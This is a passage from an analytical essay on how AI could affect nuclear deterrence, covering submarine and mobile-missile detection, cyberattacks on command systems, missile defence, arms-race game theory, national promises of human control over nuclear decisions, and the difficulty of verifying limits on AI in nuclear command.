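Even if AI made the search ten times as fast, which would be an extraordinary advance, an attacker would probably still fail to find at least one submarine in a week. A country with only one submarine at sea is much more exposed, because the attacker would have to find only that one.

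More computing power can't remove all the uncertainty. As in missile warning, a more sensitive program also raises more false alarms, here from whales, ships and random noise. A tracking program then has to decide which detections belong to the same object. Stefanick notes that when false alarms become too dense, such a program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. He also reports that neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the background noise.

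AI may help a state protect its submarines more than it helps an enemy find them. Russia and China keep their submarines near home, where they can put sensors on the seabed and record the local noise for years. This gives them better training data than a visiting navy could collect. An attack submarine sent to hunt them also risks being detected. If the defender's sensors would find the attack submarine at three times the rate at which the attack submarine would find its target, the defender has a 75% chance of finding it first.

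The main exception is an attacker that follows submarines from port in peacetime and so never has to search for them. The United States did this in the Cold War, and Lieber and Press say that at times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at this than people usually recognise, but thinks it could never have managed a splendid first strike. Trailing would be harder today, because Russian submarines are much quieter and the US attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 in 1985 to about 50 in 2022.

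Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He calls American ones at sea "essentially invulnerable" because they patrol an area about ten times larger than Russian or Chinese submarines do. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi likewise doubted that AI was close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, disagreed. He expects AI to need much less signal to detect a submarine, and would not count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years.

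Pimpale (2026) gives a more detailed reason for worry in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He expects AI to do much of the engineering that makes military equipment expensive, cutting its cost tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites and fleets of underwater drones. This argument is better than the claim that clever software will find submarines in existing data, because it assumes many more sensors.

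But Pimpale acknowledges that the lasers need clear weather and that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so drones would have to follow the submarines. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a slow submarine at great depth. He adds that a rival would see such a system being built and could prepare decoys and jamming. Pimpale shows how AI could make a search affordable, but cheaper satellites help only if they can detect some trace of the submarines.

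### Searching for mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which are easier to find than submarines. Satellites can see them, and China displays some of its launchers in parades, so a rival has pictures for training image-recognition software. Analysts already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than they can examine, and AI is suited to sorting through them.

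An attacker can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing its exact position if it can destroy everything in the area where the launcher might be. AI could shrink that area by reducing the delay between a sighting and a strike. A truck-mounted launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres half an hour after it is sighted, but only within about 35 square kilometres after five minutes. The area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter.

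However, faster analysis can't shorten the missile's flight, and the truck can keep moving for the half-hour or so that a land-based missile takes to arrive. The attacker would need to update the missile's aim in flight or fire from much closer. Pimpale points out that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would reduce the area the truck could have reached to about 140 square kilometres.

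The defender can cheaply make the search harder by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier research underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews would operate them badly. He found that simple changes in how crews operate could keep the missiles safe even from several kinds of sensor working together. His MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, reached a similar conclusion about radar satellites.

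This protection has limits. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's launchers continuously, but warned that the United States had enough warheads to threaten them anyway. Small arsenals are at greatest risk because an attacker can concentrate its sensors and weapons on a few launchers.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI could make hiding easier. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he sees AI as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than knowledge of the battlefield. A defender could use it to plan decoy movements or generate false radio traffic. The attacker would then have to be sure that its own software had detected every deception. Stefanick agrees that AI could help with deception at sea but expects a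 modest gain, since a navy can already imitate a submarine by playing a recording through an underwater loudspeaker.

Lieber and Press emphasise improvements in the technology for finding weapons. In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, their critics wrote that they would need to see this technology compared with the means of hiding weapons before accepting that those searching would gain the edge. Later research has provided much of that comparison. In *The end of MAD*, which introduces a set of studies on submarines, mobile missiles, command systems and missile defence, Glaser (2025) judged American prospects for limiting damage in a nuclear war to be "poor and declining". The studies assume that defenders adapt, so they are less reassuring about a very sudden advance in AI.

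### Stopping missiles before launch

Military planners call attempts to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because they come to the left of the launch on a timeline. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the US Army and Navy chiefs. The article says the approach was effective against North Korean missile tests under President Obama, though outsiders can't easily tell sabotage from the ordinary failures of a new missile.

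The Pentagon's 2019 review of missile defence treated attacks on an enemy's missiles before launch as part of defence. Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. A rival can't tell whether the United States would use such attacks only to stop an imminent launch or also to start a war.

AI could help to predict launches and to find flaws in an enemy's software. Rhombus, an American company with a $200 million air force contract, says that about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions its system made in 2023 (78%) were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because a system could score well by predicting routine events and still be wrong about the rare preparation for a nuclear launch. Rhombus also says that it helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani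 bases was not nuclear preparation. The same software could therefore encourage restraint or a pre-emptive attack, depending on its users' aims.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on NC3 the most likely way for AI to weaken a deterrent, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might delay the launch order long enough for its other weapons to arrive. But nuclear networks are probably among the best protected, and they often have backups that use different software or none. Attackers would need to keep their access secret for months or years, and discovery could provoke a crisis. They couldn't test their malware on the real network, so they would have to rely on a simulation based on partial knowledge of it. Even a fully successful attack might not stop a British submarine commander with a letter of last resort from launching.

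Pimpale, who is more worried about AI overall, also thinks nobody is likely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he expects AI's ability to find software flaws, which Anthropic's Mythos model showed, to help attackers confuse or delay the system. A few minutes of confusion could be enough against a country that relied on launch under attack.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence would threaten a deterrent most after a first strike had left it with only a few missiles. The defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, predict each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the predictions and the sorting. It might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

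Sorting warheads from decoys is difficult because the software has to learn what an enemy's decoys look like, and the enemy controls most of the evidence. It can hide its best decoys or mislead observers during missile tests. It can also attack from an unexpected direction or use weapons that bypass the defences, such as Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

Attacking has also been cheaper than defending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 without making the enemy's missiles cheaper, defending would become cheaper than attacking. But that is a hundredfold cut, far more than the tenfold cut he forecasts. With a tenfold cut, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the defender would probably still need several interceptors for each missile and its decoys.

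Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A smaller nuclear power therefore has more reason than Russia to worry about missile defence. Building tens of thousands of interceptors would also take years, and rivals would notice.

### Would AI in NC3 repair the damage?

A government that accepts the most worrying of these forecasts still has to decide how to respond. A rival's use of AI doesn't by itself show that the government needs AI in its own NC3, though people who argue from necessity often assume it does. For example, giving the president a faster summary of the intelligence doesn't make a submarine harder to find.

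| A rival's new ability | What would restore the deterrent | Would AI in one's own NC3 help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | More and quieter boats; decoys; seabed sensors | Hardly |
| Finding mobile missiles | More launchers; nets; decoys; irregular movement | Hardly |
| Breaking into command networks | Separate backups; corrected software; hardened radio links | Yes, for network defence |
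| Intercepting missiles | More warheads; better decoys; other means of delivery | Hardly |
| Destroying silos | Mobile or submarine-based missiles | Perhaps, by speeding up warning |

Finding every submarine would be much harder if a country had more of them. With ten at sea, each with its own patrol area and the same chance of discovery as in Stefanick's example, the chance of finding all of them in 60 days would fall from 10% to about 1%. The attacker would also need 20 attack submarines for the search, from a fleet with many other jobs in a war. AI could also help the defender with sonar or planning decoys, but this software has no role in warning the president or carrying launch orders.

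A state that kept AI out of NC3 could be most exposed in network defence. If a rival's AI finds flaws faster than human engineers can correct them, a government that refused to use AI would fall behind. However, engineers can use AI to search for flaws in a copy of their code on a separate network, and install only the corrected version. Software that detects intruders has to run on the live network, but it needs no authority over warnings or weapons. Most proposals for limits would allow both uses.

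The best argument for putting AI into more critical parts of NC3 is that a country that had lost confidence in its submarines might have to rely on firing its silo-based missiles under attack, and AI in early warning could then save valuable minutes. A government can install software much sooner than it can build new submarines, which takes many years. That speed is a real advantage, but the country would still depend on firing under attack, the posture in which a false alarm is most dangerous. It could also deploy nets and decoys and send more of its existing submarines to sea fairly quickly, and these measures would give leaders a reason to wait.

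These remedies also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warned that China would need large conventional forces to protect its missile submarines, and that its neighbours could see those forces as a bid for regional dominance. More warheads and launchers can also frighten a rival into building more. The remedies would protect the deterrent better than AI in NC3 would, but they would not prevent an arms race.

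### Two versions of the race

People who think restraint is naive often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose two nuclear-armed states each decide whether to put AI into the critical parts of NC3 ("integrate") or to leave it out ("restrain"). Each cell shows illustrative values of the outcome, first for state A and then for state B.

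| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A integrates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by integrating and 3 by restraining. If B integrates, A gets 1 by integrating and 0 by restraining. A should therefore integrate whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had restrained. Even a sincere promise by B to restrain wouldn't persuade A to do the same.

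In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the best result for everyone, and a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. The prisoner's dilemma above becomes a stag hunt if integrating alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
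| A integrates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now does best by restraining too, so mutual restraint can last. But if B integrates, A should still integrate. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If it puts that probability at q, its average payoff is 3q from restraining and 2q + (1 − q) from integrating, so restraint is better when q is above 50%.

Which of these games applies depends on whether a state gains by being the only one to integrate AI. For AI that hunts submarines and mobile launchers, it probably does, so the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Vaddi said on ChinaTalk that the United States would not want to give up better detection of enemy submarines, because it plans to attack an enemy's nuclear forces if a nuclear war begins. Lieber and Press reason that the United States will improve its sensors and precise weapons for conventional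 war anyway, so they consider an arms race "nearly inevitable" and see little benefit in restraint. Pimpale adds that a country leading in AI would have no incentive to sign a treaty that helped only its rival.

But these arguments concern AI for attacking a rival's forces, while the limits that states have debated at the UN concern AI in their own command systems. Integrating AI into early warning or presidential advice does little to help a state disarm its enemy, and it adds a risk of errors that would harm the state itself. A state therefore probably gains little by integrating alone, which fits the stag hunt better. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that fear of falling behind a rival could push the five nuclear-weapon states to adopt systems whose reliability nobody had verified. This also fits a stag hunt, since each state would be integrating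 because it expects the others to.

Even the stag hunt may overstate the danger of holding back. It assigns a payoff of 0 to a state that holds back while its rival integrates AI, but most of the remedies for a rival's AI don't require AI in NC3. If a state with secure submarines valued that outcome at 2 instead, holding back would be its best choice whatever its rival did. The rival's system might still cause a war by mistake, but copying it would add a second source of mistakes.

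The distinction between the two kinds of AI is less clear for a country that plans to destroy mobile launchers with nuclear weapons. Finding a launcher in five minutes helps little if planners need an hour to assign a weapon to it, so such a country would be tempted to automate nuclear targeting as well. The prisoner's dilemma may then describe its choices even inside NC3. This applies more to the United States than to a country that intends only to retaliate against cities.

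### How fear shortens the time to decide

A rival's AI can make nuclear war more likely even if it never finds a submarine. Suppose a leader receives a warning and has to choose between launching at once and waiting for confirmation. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and s the share of the country's forces that the leader expects to survive it. V is the value the leader places on being able to retaliate in full, and M is the harm of launching by mistake. Launching at once looks better when:

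p × (1 − s) × V > (1 − p) × M

If V and M are equal, the leader should launch only when p is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − s). A leader who expects 95% of the forces to survive would need to be at least 95% sure of the attack, while one who expects only half to survive would need to be 67% sure. In the earlier example of a single sensor raising an alarm during a crisis, the chance of a real attack was 91%. The first leader would wait and the second would launch, although 9% of such alarms would be false. Most leaders would presumably consider a mistaken launch far worse than a weakened retaliation, which raises both thresholds. But they would still need less evidence to launch if they became less confident that their forces would survive.

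The leader's decision depends on how many weapons he believes would survive, and a mistaken belief can be hard to correct. A rival can't hide thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but Winter-Levy points out that its analysis of data it already collects could improve greatly without anyone noticing. The threatened country might miss a real breakthrough or fear one that never happened. Such fears predate today's AI. Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists already thought the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike.

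Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states that fear losing their deterrent to adopt high-risk strategies to keep it. Such states might send submarines to sea and disperse their mobile launchers early in a crisis, which a rival could mistake for preparations to attack. Winter-Levy adds that launchers that drive faster are more likely to have accidents. A government that limits radio messages to avoid interception has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding. Delegating launch authority also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

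Pimpale expects governments to start relying more on launch on warning before a rival has finished building the systems they fear. The rival would then have less time to prevent a misunderstanding, and might raise its own alert level in response. In the stag hunt, the same fear makes each state think the other is less likely to hold back, so both may integrate AI even though each would have preferred that neither did.

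Governments can reduce this fear without revealing how their systems work. Lalwani advises them to be careful with statements about racing to build a wonder weapon, because such statements could encourage a nuclear arms race. Officials who exaggerate what their AI can do, perhaps to impress a rival, also give that rival a reason to launch sooner.

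## Does a human decision stay meaningful when AI informs it?

A leader who fears losing his deterrent may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have promised in some form that people will stay in control of that decision or of the weapons. The promises differ in how many steps before and after the decision they cover, and none limits how much software may shape what the leader sees.

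The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these promises and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The table compares the main ones. Its first three rows quote *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States; the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024); and the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. The other rows take their quotations from the factsheet.

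| Promise | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Every stage from warning to launch, where an action is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order, checking that it is genuine, and how the weapons function |
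| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including alerts |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no stage named |
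| US, report to the 2026 NPT conference | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning, advice, transmission and launch |
| Pakistan, submission to the UN | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

### What turns on the wording

Biden and Xi made the narrowest promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could still judge the warning data, write the president's briefing and send out his order, as long as he approved the use of the weapons himself. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it an important statement and the first of its kind by the two countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, published in July 2026, finds it unclear whether either country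 has done anything to put the promise into practice.

Section 1638 protects the human actions that carry out a president's decision, such as a crew turning its keys. An automatic "dead hand" system that fired the missiles by itself would conflict with this principle, but the principle does not apply to anything the president reads before deciding. Congress also wrote "should not" rather than "shall not", and included no reporting duty or penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, announces that final authorisation will remain "firmly under human control". Congress may well have wanted that, but the section does not guarantee it.

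The 2022 British, French and American formula covers actions both before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes warning and advice, while "executing" includes sending the order and launching the weapons. But the formula applies only to "critical" actions, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that no state has fully explained which actions must stay in human hands. It may also become clear only afterwards that an action was critical. For example, filtering out radar tracks of birds and debris is routine work for a program, but it would prove critical if one of the discarded tracks was a missile.

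In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In 2026 the Trump administration dropped those words and promised a human in the loop for informing and executing them "in all cases". The new wording could be broader, because it no longer exempts minor actions, or weaker, because a single officer in the briefing process might be enough. The Pentagon's definition of the term doesn't settle the question, because it suits firing a missile better than briefing a president. Since 2012 the Pentagon has said that a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets.

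Russia's promise is broad but names no particular action. In the Arms Control Association's translation, the country's leadership exercises "strict oversight" of nuclear weapons. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the nuclear policy newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes a version that says "strict control". Both probably translate the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean either checking on something or directing it. The newsletter describes the statement as encouraging and, to its knowledge, the first of its kind from Russia.

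In December 2024, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because AI had not yet been studied enough for even some routine tasks. That reason would weaken as the software improved. Russia made a firmer commitment in the 2026 report, where it calls its approach a constant.

China referred explicitly to nuclear weapons in 2024, but its white paper of November 2025 returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant" weapons systems, which China had used at the UN in 2021. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The drafters may have wanted one sentence to cover all weapons, and nothing in the passage withdraws the 2024 statement, but China alone decides which systems are relevant.

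Pakistan is the only one of the seven to speak of "meaningful" control. It says other states have promised this, but the word does not appear in their promises as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Pakistan also endorsed the blueprint from the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI. The blueprint repeats the 2022 formula, so on paper Pakistan supports a wider standard than China or India does.

Trump, Xi and Putin, who lead the three largest nuclear powers, had a chance to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release ‘peace declaration’ from unprecedented summit*. The full text of their declaration, which the Greek news site Newsbomb published, does not mention AI or human control.

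### Six minutes, one assessment and three options

Suppose that satellites detect missiles rising from the ocean. The president has six minutes, the limit that Lowther and McGiffin feared, to fire his silo-based missiles before the warheads arrive. An AI system merges the sensor data and writes a one-page assessment that puts the chance of a real attack at 94%. The page also lists three options in order of preference: a large strike on the enemy's remaining missiles, a smaller strike, and waiting. An officer hands the page to the president, who asks whether anyone disagrees. Nobody does, and the president chooses the large strike. Crews check their codes and turn their keys.

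The promises by Biden and Xi and by India are intact because a human decided. Section 1638 raises no obstacle either, because human crews carried out the order. China could say that a person took what its white paper calls "the ultimate responsibility" and that no weapon acted without permission. Russia's wording is harder to apply. The president's word was decisive in the sense that nothing would have happened without it, but his judgement may have added very little.

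Writing the only assessment the president sees is surely critical to informing him, so whether the 2022 formula is satisfied depends on what the officer did with that assessment. An officer who compared it with the radar data and could have stopped it was both involved and in control, as the formula requires. One who merely passed it on was involved but hardly in control, though that might be enough for the American promise of 2026.

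The three Western governments made another promise in 2022 that fits this case better. They said they would maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". They did not specify how many minutes that requires, but a rough calculation suggests that six is too few. At 240 words a minute, a president would need two and a half minutes to read a 300-word assessment and three 100-word options. If he needs another minute to prove his identity and give the order, he has two and a half left for questions. Even by the more reassuring account, American officers with direct access to the sensors needed nearly six minutes in 1979 to judge their warning false.

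Other countries may face the same problem. Su and colleagues report that Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. He was not speaking for the government, but if he was right, China's leaders would have little time to question an assessment.

A defender of AI advice could reply that presidents have never had much more than this. Officers condense the evidence, planners write the options, and the president cannot check their work. A good model's summary might even include contrary evidence that a frightened staff would leave out. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks a briefing amounts to human control merely because people wrote it. But on a conference call, the president can hear from several officers who have seen different data, and can ask one of them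 how sure she is and why. A single merged assessment may omit their disagreements.

### What the president would need

The right to refuse a recommendation is of little use to someone who has no basis for refusing. Suppose the president distrusts computers and rejects one recommendation to launch in five. If he sees only the AI's page, he cannot tell a mistaken recommendation from a correct one, so he will reject 20% of each. He prevents a fifth of the mistaken launches but also ignores a fifth of the real attacks, which is no better than rejecting recommendations at random. If he also hears directly from a radar crew, he might reject 95% of the mistaken recommendations and only 5% of the correct ones.

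The difference between the two rates roughly measures how meaningful his control is. The difference is zero when he has only the page and 90 percentage points when he also hears from the crew. These numbers are illustrative, but a government could measure real ones in exercises by planting errors in some of the briefings it gives leaders. Since American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, nobody knows how they would score.

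Independent information matters most, so at least one report has to reach the president without passing through the AI model. In 1979 the White House got such a report when an aide telephoned to say that other warning systems showed no launches. A second AI model reading the same data would not be a substitute, because it could repeat the first model's error.

The president also needs to hear dissent. Asking whether anyone disagrees is a poor way to find it when everyone in the room has read the same page. A government could assign one officer to argue that the warning is false, and give that officer access to the sensor data and a direct line to the president. It could also require the model to list the evidence against its conclusion. Kimball worries that leaders with little time could receive "a menu" of countermoves that algorithms devised. Ranking the menu makes the problem worse, because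 a hurried reader may never reach the third item. Planners could set the order of the options in peacetime and always put waiting first.

Time to decide is the hardest thing to give a leader. Better software might save a minute or two, but only a change of policy could turn six minutes into an hour. The six-minute limit is largely a choice for a country with secure submarines, but a country without them may have no way to give its leader real control in the worst case, whether people or machines write the briefing. Su and colleagues think governments could begin talks with the risks of launching on warning, particularly when AI supplies the information.

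Even a leader with enough time may not want to exercise control. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a collection of studies on AI and the decision to go to war. They accept that people remain the final arbiters when software only advises, but they expect leaders to defer to programs that seem to reason, and to treat those programs as if they could bear responsibility for the outcome. They argue this partly on the grounds that language models only imitate deliberation, which many researchers would dispute. The worry would remain even if they are wrong about that, because people would have more reason to defer to a model that reasoned well. Insisting that humans take the ultimate responsibility, as China does, does not help much, because a president can be fully responsible for a choice that he had no means of checking.

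### The argument over definitions

Russia opposes writing standards of this kind into international agreements. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But according to the Arms Control Association, it rejected the terms "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", arguing that international law does not clearly define them. It objected on the same grounds to a list of technical qualities, including reliability and explainability.

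The six-minute case supports Russia's point, because a treaty that contained only the phrase would not settle whether the president's control was meaningful. One lawyer could argue that it was, because he had three options and could have refused them all, while another could argue that it was not, because he had only one source of information.

However, states often adopt legal terms before their exact meaning is settled. Military necessity, which Russia's own delegate cited as an existing limit on AI weapons, gained much of its meaning from tribunals that applied it to particular generals. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions to protect civilians but does not list them. This reply is weaker for nuclear command than for ordinary weapons, since a court could rule on a mistaken launch only after the war. Governments would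 have to agree on more of the meaning in advance.

Principles for keeping human decisions meaningful could come from the long debate on autonomous weapons. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, which it identified as selecting and attacking targets. In 2024 the UN secretary-general summarised what states thought a human operator would need. Su and colleagues describe both and see some potential for applying such principles to nuclear forces, though they note that this is contentious. The table applies the secretary-general's list to the president's six-minute decision.

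| What an operator should have | What the president has |
|---|---|
| Enough information about the system and the situation | One assessment, and perhaps no idea of how the model fails |
| The ability to exercise judgement | A choice among three ranked options |
| The ability to limit targets, area, duration and scale | Only the limits already written into the options |
| The ability to change the mission | Almost none in the time available |
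| The ability to interrupt or switch off the system | None once the missiles have left their silos |

By this standard the president has little control, although he meets most of the promises. Unlike many drones, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, so all human control over it has to come before launch.

For conventional weapons, the United States avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It reasons that "in the loop" suggests someone steering a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is close to impossible. For nuclear weapons, it keeps the stricter-sounding "in the loop". Saalman notes that two standards could cause trouble for equipment used in both conventional and nuclear missions. A bomber's route-planning software, for example, might pass the looser test for conventional missions and still be on board when the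 bomber carries nuclear weapons.

Su and colleagues suggest that governments discuss human control of nuclear systems separately from autonomous weapons, take one function at a time, and say which features of an AI system they find destabilising. They do not propose a definition of their own. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly suggests that either the United States or China share its analysis of a particular system for the other to comment on or correct.

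This is a better answer to Russia than trying to find a better word than "meaningful", because two governments could agree that officers must see radar data separately from a model's summary without agreeing on what "meaningful" means. Such an agreement would also make the promises more specific. Su and colleagues cite two analysts, Saltini and Pan, who consider such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" without accompanying benchmarks and rules.

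Some states without nuclear weapons distrust the principle for another reason. Their officials said in closed meetings that a promise of human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, such doubts led the United States to leave the promise out of its 2023 political declaration on military AI while it was seeking other countries' support for the text. The United States kept the promise itself and repeated it in 2024 and 2026.

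### How AI can enter without anyone choosing it

All these promises depend on a government knowing where its nuclear command system uses AI. It may not know, because conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, networks and command posts, an arrangement analysts call entanglement.

In a hypothetical case of the kind that worries Shanahan most, an intelligence agency adopts a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's movements in a conventional war. The summaries go into a shared picture of the war that nuclear commanders also consult. The enemy drives some mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them from air strikes, and the model describes this as preparation for a launch. A tired officer copies the sentence into the president's briefing without knowing that a model wrote it. Nobody approved AI for nuclear use, and everyone did their job largely as usual. The 2022 promise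 applies to the sentence because it was critical to informing the president, but people cannot control what a model contributes if they do not know it was used.

Commercial models have been moving into this kind of work. Erskine and Miller describe agreements from late 2024 that gave American national security users access to models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Meta prohibited the use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", but let defence companies offer their own versions on more permissive terms. A developer's ban on nuclear uses may therefore not apply to another company's version of its model.

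According to Kimball, the Pentagon also plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems further, and STRATCOM's commander said in October 2024 that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Kimball fears that a hack of a conventional network might look like an attack on the nuclear forces connected to it, and that misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could cause an accidental nuclear strike. The misread cyberattack is the more plausible danger, because an accidental strike would have to get past codes and crews, while a misunderstanding could happen even if every system worked properly.

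Another country's AI can also affect the evidence that reaches Russia's president and his reasons for using nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance software damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it has no nuclear command system to make promises about. But every damaged radar leaves Russian officers with one fewer independent source for checking an alarm. Under Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine, its leaders also consider harm to critical state or military infrastructure when they decide whether nuclear use is justified.

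Completely separating conventional from nuclear networks would be expensive and could make nuclear forces less secure. Shared links give an order more routes to the crews after an attack, and an enemy could more easily identify satellites that carried only nuclear traffic. A government could instead keep a record of where its information came from, which would cost less. If each statement in a briefing carried a label showing which sensors it relied on and whether a model had written it, an officer could see when three agreeing reports came from the same program. The labels would also show the officer which statements to check first in the few minutes available, though they would not correct the model's mistakes and could easily be lost when people copy text in a hurry.

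## Can limits be checked, and what does waiting cost?

If two states agreed to keep AI out of some part of nuclear command, neither could easily tell whether the other had complied. A government can label the sentences that AI wrote in its own briefings, for example, but its rivals will never see the labels. Governments that want a free hand can therefore argue that a limit would make them give up a useful technology in return for a promise nobody can check, and they are largely right about the checking. They can also say that waiting does no harm, but it carries risks that depend on what a government might do while its options are open.

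### How states count missiles

Missiles are large, expensive and slow to build, so states have been able to limit their number. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). They exchanged lists of their weapons and gave every missile an identifying number. On some visits, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads.

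A few inspections could be enough, because cheating on a useful scale would involve many missiles. Suppose a state declares one warhead on each of 100 missiles but secretly puts more on 20 of them. Inspectors who choose ten missiles at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one violation. Once they announce their visit, the state has too little time to remove the extra warheads from all 20.

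Even this system needed cooperation. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Woolf (2026) points out in *Four options for arms control after New START* that when the treaty ended, both countries lost its monitoring as well as its limits.

Satellites can still detect silos, submarine bases and bombers. In TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*, Daryl Kimball says that states could verify a freeze on launchers with their own intelligence. He counts fewer than 800 launchers each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom together. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), however, warns that even a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers could become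 unstable without formal verification. The two assessments differ partly because a satellite can show a new silo but not whether it holds a missile.

### Why software is harder

A copy of a program takes up no visible space, and a server that runs an early-warning model looks the same as one that schedules maintenance. An inspector who examined every computer in a command post would learn nothing about computers elsewhere. Random sampling doesn't help much, because a state that cheats may need only a few copies, and it can delete them before a visit and restore them afterwards.

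Engineers can solve a small part of the problem with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If inspectors had the hash of a program, they could confirm on a later visit that a machine still held the same program, without reading it. But they could check only the machine in front of them, and every legitimate update would change the hash. The state would have to accept either constant inspections or long periods without corrections, and delaying a security fix is dangerous in a nuclear network.

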